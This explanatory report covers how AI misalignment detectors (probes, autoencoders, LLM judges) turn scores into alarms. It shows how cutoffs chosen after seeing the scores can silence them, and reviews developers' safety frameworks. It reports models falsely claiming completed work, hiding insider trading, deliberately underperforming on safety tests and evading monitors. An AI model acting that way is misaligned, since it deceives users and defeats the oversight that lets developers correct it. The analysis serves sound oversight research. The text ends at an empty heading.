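# Pre-registering the alarm thresholds of AI misalignment detectors

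## What is a misalignment detector, and what does its threshold decide?

A misalignment detector is a tool that scores an AI model's internal activity, written reasoning or actions for signs of deception, sabotage or similar conduct. A model is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developer and its users did not intend. Detectors matter most when misaligned conduct is not obvious from the model's answers. For example, a model may report work that it never did, fail a safety test on purpose, or delete the traces of a forbidden action. Developers use detectors when they test a model before release and, increasingly, while the public is using it.

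A detector's score does not by itself require anyone to act. Someone has to decide how high a score must be to count as a warning, and how many warnings make an alarm. Both cutoffs are thresholds. Pre-registration means recording the threshold and the method of analysis, with a date that others can check, before anyone has seen the scores. Clinical researchers do something similar when they register a trial before it begins. How useful this could be for AI depends first on what detectors measure and how well they measure it.

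### Kinds of detector

The simplest detector is the linear probe. A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, then adds the products and a constant to get a score: s = w · h + b, where h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b the constant. Researchers fit the weights to examples they have already labelled honest or deceptive.

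The probe scores one token at a time, so its builders also need a rule for combining the token scores into one score for the transcript. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) averages the scores of all but the last five tokens of a response, while *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) takes the highest token score. Taking the highest score gives a long transcript more chances to score high than a short one, so the choice of rule affects how often the detector goes off.

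Other tools turn activations into sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains one design, which uses two further copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, takes an activation and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, is trained to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation resembles the original, on the theory that a description good enough to rebuild from must contain much of what the activation encodes. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a related design, in which a model answers questions in ordinary language about another model's activations.

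These tools produce text, which must then be converted into a score. Any monitor that reads text can read their output, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares the tools on that basis. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used its autoencoders to count how often a model seemed to think it was being tested. The autoencoders' descriptions suggested this on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. Counting these cases requires deciding which phrases qualify.

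A language model can also serve as the detector by reading what another model wrote and did, which requires no access to activations. Zhang and colleagues built 477 tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment applications, each with some pressure on the agent to misreport, such as an order from an apparent authority or a broken file. A judge model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, then compared the agent's report to the user with the record of what its tools had returned, voting three times on each transcript. In one case, an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota and deleted no emails, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. Among transcripts on which the judge reached a decision, it found deception in 0 of 472 for Claude Opus 5 and 114 of 459 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

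This approach can fail because it depends on the text. A false report leaves a contradiction in the record, but a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. Natarajan and colleagues make this point when explaining why researchers turned to activations.

### From a score to an alarm

All detectors lead to a decision through the same steps. The detector scores each transcript and flags those that score above the cutoff. When the number or rate of flags reaches the trigger, the developer investigates, adds safeguards or holds back a release, depending on what it committed to in its safety framework (its published policy on which findings call for which safeguards). A developer can therefore silence an alarm by raising the cutoff, so that fewer transcripts are flagged, or by raising the trigger, so that more flags, or a higher rate of them, are needed before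 it has to act.

Two rates describe how well a cutoff works. The false positive rate is the share of harmless transcripts the detector flags, and the detection rate is the share of misaligned transcripts it flags. The scores of harmless and misaligned transcripts overlap, so lowering the cutoff raises both rates.

For example, Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to recognise false reports and tested it on 37 transcripts that contained one and 295 that did not. The same probe caught 7 of the 37 with the cutoff set at a 1% false positive rate, 21 at 2%, and all 37 at 5%. Its AUROC, a common summary measure, was an excellent 0.979. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. It doesn't depend on a cutoff, so a developer could truthfully publish the 0.979 while running the probe at the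 1% setting, where it missed 30 of the 37 false reports.

Thirty-seven cases is a small sample, and the two rates use different units. The researchers set the false positive rate per turn of the conversation but counted catches per transcript, and the agents' transcripts averaged 16 turns. If turns were independent, a 1% false positive rate per turn would flag about 15% of harmless transcripts at least once, and a 5% rate would flag about 56%. Turns within one transcript tend to resemble each other, so the real figures are probably lower, but a false positive rate is still hard to interpret without its unit.

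The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends strongly on the base rate, which is the share of all transcripts that are truly misaligned. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of correct flags is bd / (bd + (1 − b)f). Suppose a detector catches every misaligned transcript and has a false positive rate of 1%. In a test where a quarter of transcripts are deceptive, roughly what the judge found for Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 97 flags in 100 are correct. In ordinary use, where perhaps 10 transcripts in 100,000 are misaligned, the detector raises about 1,000 false flags and 10 true ones for every 100,000 transcripts, so only about one flag in a hundred is correct. Nobody knows the base rate in ordinary use with any precision. A developer with many flags to review can nearly always say that most of them are probably false, and will often be right.

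### What probes catch and what they miss

The best-known test of a deception probe comes from Apollo Research, which examines AI models for deceptive behaviour. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tried two sets of training data for the probe. One paired instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other consisted of responses to simple role-playing scenarios.

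Natarajan and colleagues, who built on this work, explain the paired instructions. The researchers tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then feed in the same factual statement as its reply, for instance one about the blue whale. They leave out the last few tokens, where the statement becomes true or false. Because the words of the statement are the same in both conditions, the probe can tell the conditions apart only by what the instruction changed inside the model.

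Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probe in situations far from its training data, where Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, hid insider trading, deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations, and played a dishonest car salesman. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the cutoff set at a 1% false positive rate on chat data unrelated to deception, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses.

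That is a strong result for such a simple tool, but the researchers judged it insufficient for a robust defence, partly because the probe sometimes fired on text that was merely about deception. Unrelated chat is an easy case for this kind of detector, so a cutoff that flags 1% of it may flag a much larger share of fiction, role-play or honest talk about fraud. The choice of harmless examples is therefore part of the threshold, along with the cutoff.

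A detector's performance on one model is weak evidence of how it will perform on another. Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B and used ten test sets. The original probe's AUROC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.984 on one set to 0.374 on a set of questions where the model had an incentive to lie about facts it could state correctly. A value below 0.5 means that honest answers tended to score as more deceptive than the lies. On deliberate underperformance the probe scored 0.518, close to chance, although Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported at least 0.96 on all their test sets with the larger Llama model.

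In one of the errors, the original probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. The researchers had told the model to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. In the scenario, an airline executive asked whether Boeing knew of software faults in the 737 MAX before the crashes, and the model answered truthfully. A probe trained on instructions about outright lying scored the same answer as honest. The researchers suggest that the original probe may react when a model says something out of keeping with its role, whether or not it is true.

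They then trained probes for 16 types of deception, including concealment, bluff and forgery. The best single probe across all ten test sets raised the average AUROC only to 0.721, while choosing the best probe for each set raised it to 0.797. The 0.797 is an upper bound, because the researchers chose each probe after seeing how the probes scored on that set. To test how well choosing in advance would work, they used artificial examples whose type of deception they knew. The probe for the matching type beat the original probe for 12 of the 16 types and ranked among the top three for 8. Matching the probe to the type of deception therefore helps, but less reliably than the upper bound suggests. A developer has to specify which type it is looking for before its threshold has a definite meaning.

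### How reliable the tools are now

Tools that produce text have limits too. Anthropic tested its autoencoders on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately given a hidden motivation. An auditor using the autoencoders identified the motivation in 12 to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% without them. That is a large relative gain, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The autoencoders' descriptions also contain invented details. Details about the transcript are easy to check, but details about the model's internal reasoning are much harder to verify, so Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods. The autoencoders also write hundreds of tokens for every activation they read, so running them on every token of a long transcript takes too much compute.

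Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the false claims in an autoencoder's descriptions of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, by adding a short final training phase in which a judge model rewarded true statements. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also gave Qwen clerical tasks with a broken tool, kept the cases in which it silently made up a result, and checked whether the descriptions mentioned the fabrication. Results on this test varied so much between training runs that differed only in their random seed that they chose not to use it to compare versions of the autoencoder. This variation complicates setting a threshold, because a developer that retrains its detector may get a different number of flags from the same model even when the model's conduct has not changed.

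In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives Anthropic's own view as of 3 December 2026. The company's interpretability team has shifted from seeking a complete account of models' inner workings to safety work that should produce results within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey says it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

This is urgent because the alternative, reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, is becoming less dependable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers will probably rely more on activation-based detectors while those detectors are still error-prone.

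### The promise behind the alarm, and who pays for it

An alarm matters because of what the developer has promised to do about it. The promise usually takes the form of an if-then commitment, which the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, set out in a 2024 primer. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer delays deployment or development until certain protections are in place. The primer's main example is a model that can guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer may release such a model only in a form from which a determined user cannot extract the advice, and must store it where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. If the developer can do neither, it should not deploy or even keep the model. Because tests are imprecise, the commitment can include a buffer, so that it takes effect when a model seems close to having the capability. Part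 of the attraction is that people who disagree about the danger can agree to the same commitment, since those who think the capability is far off expect to have to do little beyond the testing.

A commitment about misalignment has the same if-then form, but its condition is a rate of flags instead of a capability. That condition is unusually easy to adjust, because the developer typically builds the detector, picks the harmless examples, sets the cutoff and the trigger, and then reads the result. The developer also faces delay, extra safeguards and lost revenue when the alarm goes off, so it has a conflict of interest in deciding what counts as an alarm.

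Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has conceded something similar about the company's safety reports, which run to hundreds of pages. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes his September 2026 essay as saying "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Amodei was arguing for outside evaluators inside AI companies, and his remark was about disclosure, but it applies at least as strongly to thresholds, because a small change in one number can remove a finding that a report would otherwise have had to include.

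The flag on the Boeing answer was a mistake, and an engineer acting in good faith who saw many like it would have good reason to raise the threshold. An engineer under pressure to ship could cite the same mistakes to justify the same change. If the developer sets the threshold only after looking at the scores, an outsider can't tell from the final number which reason led to it.

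## How much changes when the threshold is chosen after the scores are seen?

The effect of moving a threshold is easiest to work out for a detector whose error rates are known exactly. No real detector meets that condition, so this example uses a hypothetical one. Its scores for harmless transcripts follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. Its scores for deceptive transcripts follow the same curve shifted up to a mean of 3. This would be a good detector by current standards, with an AUROC of 0.983, about the same as that of Zhang and colleagues' probe.

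### A worked example

Before testing a new model, the developer registers a cutoff of 2.326 and plans to flag any transcript that scores above it. This cutoff flags 1% of harmless transcripts and 75% of deceptive ones. The developer plans to score 10,000 transcripts. If all of them are harmless, it should expect 100 flags, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. It therefore sets the alarm to go off at more than 130 flags, three standard deviations above 100. A harmless model would set off this alarm only once or twice in a thousand tests.

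If 50 of the 10,000 transcripts are deceptive, the 9,950 harmless ones produce about 99.5 flags and the deceptive ones about 37.5, for a total of about 137. The total will sometimes be 130 or lower by chance, so the alarm sounds about 75% of the time.

The developer looks at the scores and raises the cutoff to 2.5, leaving the trigger at 130. The expected number of flags drops to about 96, and the chance that the alarm sounds falls below one in ten thousand. Yet the detector is hardly worse at telling deceptive transcripts from harmless ones. Its detection rate falls from 75% to 69%, so it misses about three more of the 50 deceptive transcripts. Of the 41 or so flags that disappear, about 38 were false, so the developer could accurately announce that the change removed about 38 false flags and only three true ones.

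The alarm stops sounding because a trigger of 130 made sense only with the old cutoff. At 2.5, a harmless model produces about 62 flags, with a standard deviation of about 8, so the same three-deviation rule puts the trigger at 86. The expected 96 flags exceed that, and the alarm has about an 88% chance of sounding. This is higher than the original 75% because the stricter cutoff removes a larger share of the false flags than of the true ones. Raising the cutoff to 2.5 therefore improves the alarm if the trigger is lowered to 86 but disables it if the trigger stays at 130, so a developer that registers only one of the two numbers has committed itself to very little.

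Much smaller changes are enough when the count is close to the trigger. A cutoff of 2.35 lowers the expected count to about 130. The developer can also keep the cutoff and require five standard deviations instead of three, which raises the trigger to 150. Particle physicists require five before they announce a discovery.

| Cutoff | Alarm sounds above | Expected flags | Detection rate | Chance of an alarm |
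|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.326 | 130 | 137 | 75% | about 75% |
| 2.4 | 130 | 118 | 73% | about 9% |
| 2.5 | 130 | 96 | 69% | under 0.01% |
| 2.5 | 86 | 96 | 69% | about 88% |
| 2.326 | 150 | 137 | 75% | about 10% |

Raising the cutoff after seeing the scores can hide only a limited amount of deception. Under the registered threshold, the expected count reaches the trigger when about 41 transcripts in 10,000 are deceptive. With the cutoff at 2.5 and the trigger still at 130, about 99 must be deceptive. If 200 were deceptive, the count would be about 199 at the higher cutoff, and the alarm would still sound. To prevent that, the developer would have to raise the cutoff to about 2.9, where the detector misses nearly half of the deceptive transcripts, and that would be hard to defend to anyone who asked for the detection rate.

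### Choosing among several analyses

Besides the cutoff and the trigger, the developer chooses how to combine token scores into a transcript score, which harmless examples to use for setting the cutoff, and which transcripts to leave out. Suppose these choices give five defensible versions of the analysis, and each has a 75% chance of raising the alarm on the model with 50 deceptive transcripts. If the versions were independent, the chance that all five raise it would be 0.75⁵, or 24%. A developer who ran all five and reported one that raised no alarm, if there was one, would therefore cut the chance of reporting an alarm from 75% to 24%.

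Real versions would not be independent, because they score the same transcripts. A transcript with strong signs of deception tends to score high in all of them, and a batch with many odd but harmless transcripts raises all five counts. With perfect agreement, the chance of finding a quiet version would be 25%, the same as with a single analysis. If each pair of flag counts had a correlation of 0.8, the chance would be about 43%. Correlation therefore reduces what a developer can gain by choosing among analyses, but at realistic levels the gain is still substantial.

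*Publication bias in situ* (2004) shows how quickly the number of possible analyses grows. Epidemiologists who measure exposure to a hazard in ten ordered categories can divide the exposed from the unexposed in nine places. They have 36 more options if they can also compare the top few categories with the bottom few and leave out the middle. Researchers usually choose the clearest contrast, which biases the result towards finding an effect.

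### Evidence from medical tests

Medical researchers face the same problem whenever they turn a questionnaire score or laboratory measurement into a positive or negative result, and they have measured its size. They call the detection rate sensitivity. Specificity is the share of people without the condition who test negative, or one minus the false positive rate.

Several simulation studies found that picking a cutoff from the data makes a test look more accurate than it is, especially in small samples. Ewald reported in 2006 that choosing cut points post hoc had introduced bias into diagnostic research. Leeflang, Moons and colleagues examined the size of the bias and ways to reduce it in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection* (2008). Most of this early work used invented distributions of scores, like the example above, so it did not show how large the effect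 would be with real patients.

Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) studied this question for the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. They pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants, of whom 4,541 had major depression, and treated the pool as the whole population. The cutoff with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity in this population was a score of 8 or higher, which had a sensitivity of 80.4% and a specificity of 82.0%. They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes, chose the best cutoff for each sample by the same rule, and compared the accuracy in the sample with the accuracy in the population.

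In samples of 100 people, the chosen cutoff ranged from 2 to 21. All the samples came from one population, so the spread of "best" cutoffs was due to chance alone. Sensitivity was overestimated by an average of 6.4 percentage points in samples of 100, 4.9 in samples of 200, 2.2 in samples of 500 and 1.8 in samples of 1,000. Specificity stayed within a point of its true value, partly because each sample contained many more people without depression than with it. When the researchers instead applied the cutoff of 8 to every sample, the average error in sensitivity was at most 0.8 points at any sample size.

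This matters because studies of depression questionnaires are normally small. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 such studies, with a median of 194 participants and about 20 cases of depression. Three quarters of the studies found a best cutoff that differed from the standard one, and in 40% of those the researchers recommended their own. Tests of misalignment detectors can be just as small. The probe test by Zhang and colleagues contained 37 false reports, which is between the number of depression cases in a sample of 200 and in a sample of 500. A developer that chose the best-looking cutoff on such a test and quoted the detection rate from the same test could expect to overstate that rate by a few points.

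A few points may not sound like much. The distortion is far larger when researchers use the cutoff to decide whether there is an effect at all, which is closer to what an alarm does. Altman, Lausen and colleagues (1994) warned of this in *Dangers of Using "Optimal" Cutpoints in the Evaluation of Prognostic Factors*. The practice they had in mind is to try every cutoff within a range and keep the one with the smallest p-value. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the factor made no difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05.)

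In *Estimating the Effect of a Prognostic or Risk Factor*, Holländer, Sauerbrei and Schumacher used records of 109 women with breast cancer to test whether the share of tumour cells copying their DNA predicted how long a patient would live without a relapse or similar event. Of the cutoffs they tried, 10.7% gave the smallest p-value, 0.007, and patients above it appeared to have 2.37 times the risk of those below. Correcting for the number of cutoffs tried raised the p-value to 0.123, which is little evidence of a difference in risk.

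The researchers then shuffled the tumour measurements at random among the patients, to remove any real connection with survival, and repeated the search 100 times. It produced a significant result in 44 runs, or 5 with the correction. A cutoff fixed beforehand should produce about 5. In *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, Altman and Royston (2006) concluded that researchers should never use the method, but many still do. *The prognostic utility of pre-treatment neutrophil-to-lymphocyte-ratio (NLR) in colorectal cancer*, a 2021 review of research on a blood marker, found that about half of the studies had taken their cutoffs from the data, with values from 1.975 to 5.62.

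The medical results do not fully apply to AI developers. A medical researcher usually hopes that the test will look accurate or the marker important, and so picks the cutoff with the most striking result. A developer facing an expensive safety commitment hopes for an unremarkable result, and would look for a cutoff that gives one. The researchers' computers also tried every cutoff, which a developer might not do. But in both cases, anyone who can see the scores can fit the cutoff to chance patterns in one batch. The shuffled data show how much this can change the result, even when the cutoff is the only number being adjusted.

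Medical journals have responded by asking for disclosure. Under the STARD checklist, which Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016) explain in *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*, researchers should give the reason for each cutoff and say whether they specified it beforehand or found it by exploring the data. Yet according to Arredondo Montero (2025), in *A tailored fit that doesn't fit all*, reviewers who rate the quality of studies often assume that researchers fixed a threshold in advance just because the paper states it. Readers of a safety report that gives a precise cutoff could easily make the same mistake.

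### Why no bad faith is needed

So far the developer has looked at several results and picked one. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that researchers can have the same problem even when they run only one analysis and don't look for a favourable result, if they would have analysed different data differently. Rubin (2017), in *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem*, gives the example of a researcher who transforms a variable because it is skewed in this sample, but would have left it alone in another. The analysis they would have run on that other sample counts as an additional test and raises the chance of a false finding, even though nobody ran it.

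This is why researchers' sincere denials that they fished for significance settle little. In *scientific surprise two step*, Gelman (2014) describes how critics usually reply to such denials, which is that the researchers' choices still depended on the data. Both sides can be right. In *questions about too good to be true*, also from 2014, Gelman lists the choices that one study had left open, including which cases to exclude and which comparisons to make. The researchers' general hypothesis was compatible with many options for each.

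A developer's general hypothesis, that a high rate of flags indicates misalignment, leaves just as much undecided. Suppose the 10,000 transcripts in the invented example come in equal numbers from ten kinds of task, with the deceptive ones spread evenly. An engineer notices that fiction produced the most flags. The detector quite plausibly misfires on fiction, so the engineer excludes those 1,000 transcripts and correctly applies the three-deviation rule to the other 9,000, which gives a trigger of 118. The engineer does this once and reports the result.

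But one kind of task will always come top, even if the detector treats all ten alike. If legal work had come top, the engineer could have found an equally plausible reason to exclude it. If the developer had decided before the test to leave out fiction, the alarm would have about a 69% chance of sounding, slightly below the original 75% because there is less data. If the developer leaves out whichever kind of task came top, the chance is about 50%, even though the cutoff and the trigger's rule haven't changed.

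The engineer may also be right about fiction, since real probes can misfire on text that is merely about deception. But the scores that led to the exclusion are poor evidence for it, because the engineer would have found something to exclude in any case. A fair test would use a new batch of harmless fiction.

### Motivated reasoning, and what advance choice leaves open

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) make a similar argument about AI companies in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They discuss limits on estimated harm, such as a rule that a model must not raise the likelihood of a certain kind of cyberattack by more than a stated amount. A company that already has a risk estimate and a product waiting to be released has strong incentives to argue that the estimated risk is acceptable. That is much harder to argue if the company has already said how much risk is too much. Koessler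 et al. describe setting the limit in advance as a way to prevent motivated reasoning, which starts from the conclusion one wants to reach.

The argument rests on incentives, and Koessler and colleagues offer no experiment to support it. Evidence on whether registration changes what people do has to come from fields that have tried it. The reasoning suits detectors well, because neither an honest engineer nor a cynical one can adjust a threshold to scores that do not exist yet. Koessler and colleagues add that where AI increases an existing risk, such as cyberattacks, someone has to estimate the existing risk before setting the limit, but the limit still comes before the estimate of what the model adds. The equivalent for a detector is to measure the false positive rate on harmless transcripts, then fix the threshold, and only then score the new model.

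Koessler and colleagues also see the main weakness, which is that a company that can no longer argue about the limit has more reason to produce a low risk estimate, and risk estimates are uncertain enough to allow this. A detector's score is more mechanical than an expert's guess about bioterrorism, but the developer controls how it is computed. Subtracting 0.174 from every score has the same effect as raising the cutoff from 2.326 to 2.5. Nobody would do that openly, but a new way of averaging token scores, or a retrained probe, could lower the scores by as much while the registered numbers stayed the same.

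The developer also chooses which transcripts to score. If it mixes in routine tasks until only 25 of the 10,000 are deceptive, the expected count falls to about 118 and the chance of an alarm to about 12%. It can also repeat the test. Each new batch from the same model has a 25% chance of raising no alarm, and the results are close to independent because the transcripts are new. After five batches, the chance that at least one raises no alarm is 76%, and a developer that had registered its threshold but not the number of tests could report only that batch.

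Fixing a threshold early does not make it a good one. A developer could register a cutoff of 2.5 and a trigger of 130 from the start, follow them exactly, and almost never have the alarm go off. Its earlier models' scores would give it a fair idea of this before it saw the new model's scores. Outsiders can judge such a threshold only if the developer publishes its reasons, including how it weighs the harm of a missed deception against that of a false flag.

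Motivated reasoning is also possible after the alarm. Because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions for now but not determine them. That is sensible, and detectors are error-prone too, but a company that treats a crossed threshold as one consideration among several can still talk itself out of acting on it. To keep some pressure on the company to act, Koessler and colleagues suggest measures such as requiring it to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests with outside evaluators.

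Choosing a threshold in advance also has a drawback, because the assumptions behind it may not hold for the new model. Suppose the new model's harmless transcripts score 0.13 higher on average than those the developer used to set the cutoff, perhaps because the model writes in a different style. The false positive rate rises from 1% to 1.4%, a completely harmless model produces about 140 flags, and the alarm has about an 80% chance of sounding. The developer would have a sound reason to change the registered threshold, but would discover that reason only after seeing the scores.

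## What have AI developers done with their thresholds so far?

AI developers have repeatedly rewritten their safety frameworks, sometimes within days of a test result or a release. Most of those changes concern capability thresholds, such as how much help a model can give someone who wants to build a weapon. The companies disclose much less about misalignment detectors, and they have not disclosed a flag rate at which they would hold a model back.

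### What the companies disclose about misalignment alarms

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. Its core is a table that lists thresholds, summarises what Anthropic itself plans to do, and sets out what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should do.

The threshold for misalignment has no number. A model meets it if people rely on it heavily, it has wide access to sensitive assets, and it is capable enough of independent action and subterfuge that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to apply first to models that AI companies use internally, because those models could influence how their successors are trained and what evidence people see about their safety.

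Once a model fits the description, the developer should make "a strong argument" that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. Anthropic says the argument might cite limits on what models can reach inside the company, tests showing that they cannot sabotage work unnoticed, monitoring, and evidence that they have no tendency to deceive. A detector's flags would be part of that evidence. Anthropic does not say how many flags would make the argument fail.

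The strong argument is also in the right-hand column, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to unilaterally. In the middle column, it promises regular Risk Reports that describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall level of risk. It expects to be able to make the strong argument continually, but does not guarantee this.

The company says it gives no numbers because it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It concedes that this is a problem because developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment.

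Under a policy like this, the developer in the invented example could release its model without breaking any rule, even though its 137 expected flags exceed its trigger of 130. Its staff would have to account for the 137 flags in a written argument. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) decide whether such an argument is good enough. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board must approve.

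Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and another in August. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the main change was that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

The contents pages of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) list eight claims behind the rating, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, unnoticed misalignment across a wide range of situations is very unlikely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic divides the risk into kinds of misalignment. The risk from each kind is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do and the share of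 that harm the safeguards would fail to prevent. But the claims use words such as "unlikely" where the formula requires numbers, so nobody can multiply them to check the result.

As Mowshowitz also points out, "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions. In August, Anthropic resolved this vagueness against its own interest. It wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. This was a cautious decision, but no rule required it or would have stopped Anthropic from keeping the old rating. The two ratings also differ somewhat in scope, since the chapter in Anthropic's February report was about "sabotage" and the corresponding August chapter is about "misalignment in high-stakes settings".

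### A real monitor with two stages

The August report is more specific about the monitors that Anthropic runs on its own employees' use of its models. According to Mowshowitz, they work in two stages. First, a Claude model reviews another model's outputs and actions and flags signs of deception, sabotage or attempts to weaken security. The second stage filters out common kinds of false alarm, summarises the rest and passes the most worrying cases to researchers, who read about 50 a week.

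In Anthropic's tests, the first stage caught most of the misconduct. The second stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but it also discarded some true positives, and in two of the test cases it discarded most of them.

That tradeoff may still be worthwhile. In the earlier example, a detector raises 10 true flags and 1,000 false ones. A second stage as strict as Anthropic's would leave about five of the false flags. If it also discarded half of the true ones, five of those would remain, and about half of all remaining flags would be correct instead of one in a hundred. Researchers who can read 50 cases a week could then review every flag, but they would never see the other five misaligned transcripts.

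Anthropic disclosed both sides of this exchange, though it did not have to. Reporting only the 185-fold reduction would have been truthful and would have given a much better impression.

The second-stage filter is in effect another cutoff, and its designers must have looked at first-stage flags to learn which false alarms were common. Unless they then test the filter on new transcripts, it will probably look better than it is, as the depression cutoffs did.

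A limit on how many transcripts researchers read each week can also act as a cutoff. Suppose the researchers in the invented example read the 50 highest-scoring transcripts each week, and nearly all transcripts are harmless. With 10,000 transcripts a week, the 50th highest score is about 2.58, and the researchers see about 66% of the deceptive transcripts. If traffic doubles and they still read 50, the effective cutoff rises to about 2.81 and the share they see falls to about 58%, without anyone deciding to relax the monitoring or any document recording the change.

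### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds, High and Critical, for three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the Critical level could open new ones. OpenAI put the behaviours closest to misalignment, such as deliberately underperforming on tests and undermining safeguards, in separate "research categories" that have no such thresholds.

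When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that 2.1% of the model's reasoning responses in realistic conversations were deceptive, down from 4.8% for its earlier model o3. It did not say what percentage would have delayed the release, so readers cannot tell whether 2.1% was well below a limit, just below it, or not compared with any limit.

Google DeepMind has come closer to setting a threshold for misalignment itself. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework defines two levels of "instrumental reasoning". A model reaches the first when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. The company proposes to respond by automatically monitoring the model's written reasoning. A model reaches the second level when the company can no longer rule out the danger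 even with that monitoring.

These levels concern what a model can do. The first level calls for a monitor, but the framework gives no figure for how many flags a developer should tolerate.

The companies do use numbers for capabilities. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has a test called CoBench, which asks models to diagnose the causes of technical problems that its own staff once solved. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would correspond to a model that could fully replace its researchers. An internal model called Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Even these numbers depend on which tasks the company included. It had removed those that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could already do reliably. If it had kept them, all the scores would be higher, and 85% would correspond to a different level of capability.

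### Anthropic once fixed its tests in advance

Anthropic keeps a changelog and old versions of its policy online, so the policy's history is unusually easy to follow. The company has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

The first version of Anthropic's policy came closest to pre-registration because it called for evaluations specified beforehand. Anthropic dropped that approach in version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024. Since then, its staff have had to make the case that a model is far enough from a threshold. In the changelog, Anthropic says that predefined tests can miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests change too often for the board to approve them in advance.

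The same update relaxed the response to a model that can copy itself and adapt without human help. Under the first version, such a model would automatically have required stronger safeguards. Anthropic made this ability a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing and faster preparation. It had come to believe that such abilities, at the level it first had in mind, did not call for the stronger safeguards.

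Anthropic also published a review of its own compliance. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced the tasks that the policy named for testing autonomy, and believed the replacements were better. Some evaluations did not use standard techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. In one area, Anthropic had not designed the evaluations to show the safety margin that the policy required, which was that a model have about one-sixth the effective computing power of one that would reach the threshold.

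Anthropic judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk, and it is probably right about the three days. More importantly, after falling short of two of its rules, it made them easier to meet. It extended the interval from three months to six, and replaced the six-fold margin with a general requirement to estimate how further progress would affect the results. Its reasons were plausible, but it discovered them by missing the target. A rushed evaluation can be worse than a late one, and nobody knew how to measure a six-fold margin with confidence.

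In March 2025 Anthropic dropped another advance commitment, which was to define the evaluations for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It promised instead to reconsider its list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

### Changes close to a release

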